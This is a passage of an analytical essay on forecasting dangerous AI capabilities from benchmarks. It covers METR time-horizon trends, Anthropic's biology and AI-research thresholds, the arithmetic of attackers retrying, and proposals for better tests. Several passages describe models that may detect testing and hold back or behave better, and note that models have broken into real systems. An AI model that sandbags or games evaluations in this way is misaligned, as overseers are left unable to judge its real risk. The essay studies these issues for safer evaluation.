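The best explanation is probably that some tests use the same standard of success as real work. A computer can check a proof by the same rules whether the problem comes from a benchmark or has been open for a century. Models that did well on mathematical tests have since produced new mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Breaking into a computer also counts as success both in an exercise and outside it, although real defences vary more.

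In software and research, automatic tests capture only part of what people want. They can check whether a patch works or a number improves, but a maintainer also wants code that other people can read, and a reviewer wants research on a worthwhile question. This only partly explains OpenAI's figures, because engineers can measure the speed and accuracy of the software that runs its models, yet agents failed at most of the complex coding jobs on it. The difficulty of the work matters as well as how easy it is to grade.

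AI tests, like robotics contests, also leave out parts of the real task. The written biology tests did not require steady hands or weeks of patient repetition, just as Amazon's contest shelves had no elastic bands. Hong, Burnham and Bye add that developers sometimes train models towards a benchmark and that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade. Both problems would be familiar to contest organisers. They also note that designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones, not to compare models with people, so a large rise in the score may correspond to a small rise in usefulness.

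Mistakes also do more harm in some kinds of work than in others. A mathematician can let a model fail a thousand times and keep the one proof the checker accepts, and an intruder needs only one way in. But an employer has to separate the bad work from the good before using any of it. Owen and Bye found that the misleading write-ups forced researchers to check each of the models' results, which used up some of the time the models were supposed to save.

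## What does the record imply for forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities?

Developers and governments cannot wait for a deployment record when the outcome of interest is an epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks. They therefore try to forecast dangerous capabilities, meaning an AI system's ability to cause or assist severe harm, and they rely heavily on tests to do so. The robotics record suggests where such forecasts go wrong, but it is an imperfect guide because attackers need different things from a machine than warehouse managers do.

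### From a test score to a risk

A forecaster who relies on benchmarks chooses a threat, picks tasks to represent it, fits a trend to the scores of successive models, extends the trend to a threshold, and infers how much risk there will be once models reach it.

METR's "time horizon", the best-known trend of this kind, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. In biology, Anthropic worries about sophisticated people who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

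Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for this threat. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

| Step | METR's time horizon | Anthropic's biology thresholds | Lesson from robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a threat | No particular threat | Known weapons (CB-1), novel weapons (CB-2) | Define the outcome: forecasts for driverless taxis and for cars on sale had different errors |
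| Pick tasks | Mostly software and research | Exercises with experts, trials with and without AI, automatic tests | Courses left out pedestrians, radiation and elastic bands |
| Fit a trend | Task length against release date | Comparison with earlier models | Progress on a repeated task may not extend to other tasks |
| Extend it to a threshold | Readers choose a task length | No date: the company judges each model | No scoreboard contained a date |
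| Infer the risk | Left to readers | Safeguards depend on the threshold | Reliability, cost and human help decided who used the machines |

### How a time horizon works

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long an expert would need for each task, then fits a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the model's chance of success as

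*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging this gives the task length at which a model should succeed with any chosen probability *p*, a formula that METR (2026) also uses:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Those two values imply a *β* of about 0.6, and the formula then gives a horizon for any other success rate:

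| Required success rate | Task length for Opus 4.6, in human time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19 seconds |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 20% | 123 hours |
| 5% | 1,700 hours |

METR estimated only the 80% and 50% values. The 5% value should not be taken literally, because METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. But the spread shows that the same model can be useless to a customer who needs 99% reliability and useful to someone who can tolerate 19 failures in 20 attempts.

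### How firm is the trend?

The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons themselves. Timing people is slow and expensive, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the version it released in January. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

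A steady doubling time also doesn't mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, took much more. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that future doublings will be about as hard as past ones.

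In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements. The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

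### From the trend to a date

Suppose a forecaster decides that the danger begins when models can do software tasks that would take a person a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. Metavert gives an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The number of doublings still needed at 50% success is

log₂(167 / 17.4) ≈ 3.3

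Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months over the long run. Newsroom America gives four months, which fits recent models better. The choice of doubling time and success rate changes the date by more than two years:

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 80% success | March 2028 | August 2029 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, so the date in the top left cell could fall between October 2026 and September 2027.

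None of these dates shows when a model could help make a weapon. METR (2026) cautions that time horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. They were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved using a computer by sight. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes. A software trend is therefore a poor basis for predicting laboratory skill.

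Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated horizons are far too long even for AI research. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as the horizon Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one for Google. The comparison is rough, because it estimates METR horizons from a separate index of benchmark results and the company figures depend on which tasks staff hand over. But it is consistent with METR's own finding that maintainers would reject many patches that pass automatic tests.

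A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months to three years, but would not be grounds to dismiss the trend. Naam believes the gap is growing, in which case the delay would be longer. The gap applies to useful work inside a company, and whether it also applies to an attack depends on how closely the attack resembles such work.

### A threshold with a number

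Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic will consider the threshold met when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

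Even a doubling in the pace of AI progress can be hard to measure. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

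So the answer depends on the method, and experts disagree. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thinks the findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

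Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it did this to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, but it leaves readers in much the same position as when a robot maker publishes its medals but not its completion rates.

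### A threshold without one

The biology thresholds are not defined by a number. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. On 9 November it released Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply for access, and released the same model with stronger safeguards to everyone else as Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

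*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a test in which participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. But no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

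The participants' statements deserve little weight, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged whether AI was helping them. The feasibility scores are better evidence. They support Anthropic's conclusion, because a model that saves people two or three weeks on plans that probably would not work has not replaced a rare expert.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but not with how the company reached it. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and describes such decisions as ultimately based on "vibes". Each model does a little better than the last, and each time the company decides that the improvement is not enough to cross the threshold. Someone may eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and Mowshowitz doubts that these exercises would detect this in advance.

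This is the most useful criticism of the biology judgement, because Anthropic could act on it without agreeing that the danger is near. DARPA announced its ten-hour limit before the desert races, so nobody could argue afterwards about whether a car had met it. A biology exercise could have a pass mark too, such as a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 from at least two teams. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a single number would be arbitrary and that experts should consider all the evidence. They could still do so if Anthropic published the number in advance and explained any decision that departed from it.

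### Could a dangerous ability appear suddenly?

Some evidence supports forecasts of a sudden rise. When Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Robots have also improved abruptly, for example between the desert races of 2004 and 2005.

Unlike driverless cars, AI can help design its successors, which gives it another route to rapid progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both would accept that the extrapolation could fail. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR found in its November update that models were weaker at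 work that requires judgement.

Naam and Mowshowitz can both be right, because benchmark trends can exaggerate how much useful work models do today and still give too little warning of a change.

### An attacker can discard failures

Robots went into paid work once they were reliable, affordable and legal. An attacker may not need any of these. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

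1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The rule of three also works in reverse, so about 3/0.05, or 60, attempts give a 95% chance. No warehouse would buy a robot that dropped 19 items out of 20, but a criminal might be delighted with a program that broke into one company in 20.

The calculation overstates the threat when attempts are not independent. A model that fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge will probably fail on every retry. A failure can also end the campaign. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught, which rules out further attempts, the chance of success within 20 attempts falls to about 32%. The attacker also has to recognise a success. An intruder can tell immediately whether a password works, but someone with a written plan for a novel weapon cannot tell from the text whether it is correct.

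The robotics record is a better guide to biological weapons than to hacking. Making a biological weapon takes materials, physical steps and weeks of skilled work, so small failure rates compound much as they do when a robot picks a 12-item order. If five steps each have a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of attempts will get through all five. An attacker can improve these odds by repeating failed steps, but only if they can tell which steps failed. Hacking attempts take little effort and there are many targets, and the accidents of 2026 have already shown that models can break into some real systems.

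Software also spreads faster than machines. To expand, Waymo has to build cars, map each city and get permission from regulators. Somebody with a copy of a model can run more copies the same day, limited mainly by the number of chips available. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users partly substitutes for a regulator, but such controls stop working if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or a developer publishes them. Forecasters should therefore not assume that years will pass between a model's high score and its use in an attack, even though robots took years to get from high scores to real-world use.

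### When tests understate what a model can do

Contest teams wanted to win, so they brought their best robot, chose their own software and often worked through the night before the event. Testers of dangerous AI capabilities have to draw out a model's best performance themselves (called elicitation), and may have only a few days to do it before release.

Test conditions can greatly change a model's score. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that could not write out their reasoning before answering. Under that restriction, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes. Metavert lists 5.7 hours for the slightly older GPT-5.4 on METR's tasks, where models can reason and use tools. The tasks differ, so the more than 100-fold gap doesn't measure how much reasoning adds. But a tester who accidentally restricted a model this way would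 badly underestimate its abilities.

Unlike the robots in these contests, a language model may detect signs that it is being tested. If it then holds back, its score will be too low, and running more trials won't correct the error. It might also behave better than it would elsewhere, which would make it look safer without changing its measured ability. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the document that reports its test results, has a section on cases where the model mentions a grader in its reasoning, according to Mowshowitz's list of the card's contents. The absence of such mentions is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise a test, because it could do so without mentioning it.

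People can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools. In the biology exercise, the teams had significant operational problems, some of which Anthropic attributed to its products and tools, not necessarily to the model. Better tools could therefore make the same model more useful to an attacker a few months after the test. DARPA didn't have to consider this when it scored a car on race day, because thousands of outsiders weren't going to improve that car over the following year.

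A company that underestimates a model's ability to help with weapons may release it with too few safeguards, which is more dangerous than wasting money on a robot whose contest results overstated its ability. Overestimates also do harm, because safeguards block legitimate biologists too, and repeated false alarms would make people more likely to ignore the next warning.

### Better tests

Testers could borrow several features from the more informative contests, with changes to allow for attackers.

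Amazon made half of the products new in 2017, and testers could do the same with their tasks for each new model, keeping the other half for comparison. This would make it harder for a model to do well by remembering answers from its training data. New tasks are expensive, especially long ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most jobs that take people more than 16 hours are not self-contained, so they are hard to turn into tests. The main objection is that outsiders cannot check secret tasks for mistakes, but an independent group could hold the tasks and publish each set once testers stop using it.

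Attackers can get help from other people, so banning help would make the test less realistic. Testers could instead count the help by running three versions, with a person alone, the model alone and the two together, and logging each correction or hint. The person should sometimes be a beginner and sometimes an expert, because CB-1 and CB-2 concern different people. This would require observers, roughly three times as many runs, and a definition of help, which will be debatable, as California's rules for counting stopped taxis are.

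A tester should report the success rate for a single attempt, which customers need, and the chance of at least one success in 20 or 100 attempts, which matters more to attackers. Rare successes soon become too expensive to measure this way. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 60,000 independent attempts without a success. At $3,000 each, the amount of model use that Kirgis and colleagues allowed per research question, those attempts would cost $180 million. Repeating the same few tasks also would not provide independent evidence. For threats that are hard to carry out, it makes more sense to record how far each attempt gets, as in the laboratory trial with novices, because progress on intermediate steps can give a warning before anyone completes the whole task.

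Every result should come with a list of what the test left out and whether each omission probably makes the score too high or too low. A written biology test leaves out manual skill, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Testing a model with poor tools can hide what it is able to do, so the score is too low. The list takes little effort to write, but it could show an attacker which steps are hardest. METR's assessment of Anthropic partly addresses this problem with a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

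The Ulm cleaning robot's trouble with coffee appeared only when the robot worked in public. AI testers could look for similar surprises by watching real biologists or security staff use a model on harmless work for several weeks. Such field trials are slow and expensive. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices offered participants almost 24,000 hours of sessions in total, and much stronger models were available by the time its results came out. Testers could reduce the delay by starting with a pre-release model and repeating only the most informative tasks with its successors. A more basic problem is that nobody can ethically run a field trial of a weapon, so even a realistic trial has to use a harmless stand-in.

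Before each test, developers and outside forecasters could publish probabilities for specific results. These could be scored with the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance, and another 70%, that at least one team using Anthropic's next model will score 6 or more out of 10 for feasibility. If no team does, the first forecaster scores 0.04 and the second 0.49, and the lower score is better. Over dozens of such questions, the scores would show whether people who discount benchmark trends or people who expect a leap predict test results more accurately.

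Forecasting test scores costs little money, but developers would have to repeat the same exercise and publish results that might embarrass them. People who forecast test scores well also might not forecast attacks well. Forecasting attacks directly has worse problems, because serious attacks are rare and a warning that leads a developer to add safeguards may prevent the attack it predicted. Safeguards don't change the unprotected model's test scores, so forecasters can at least check whether they predicted those scores correctly.
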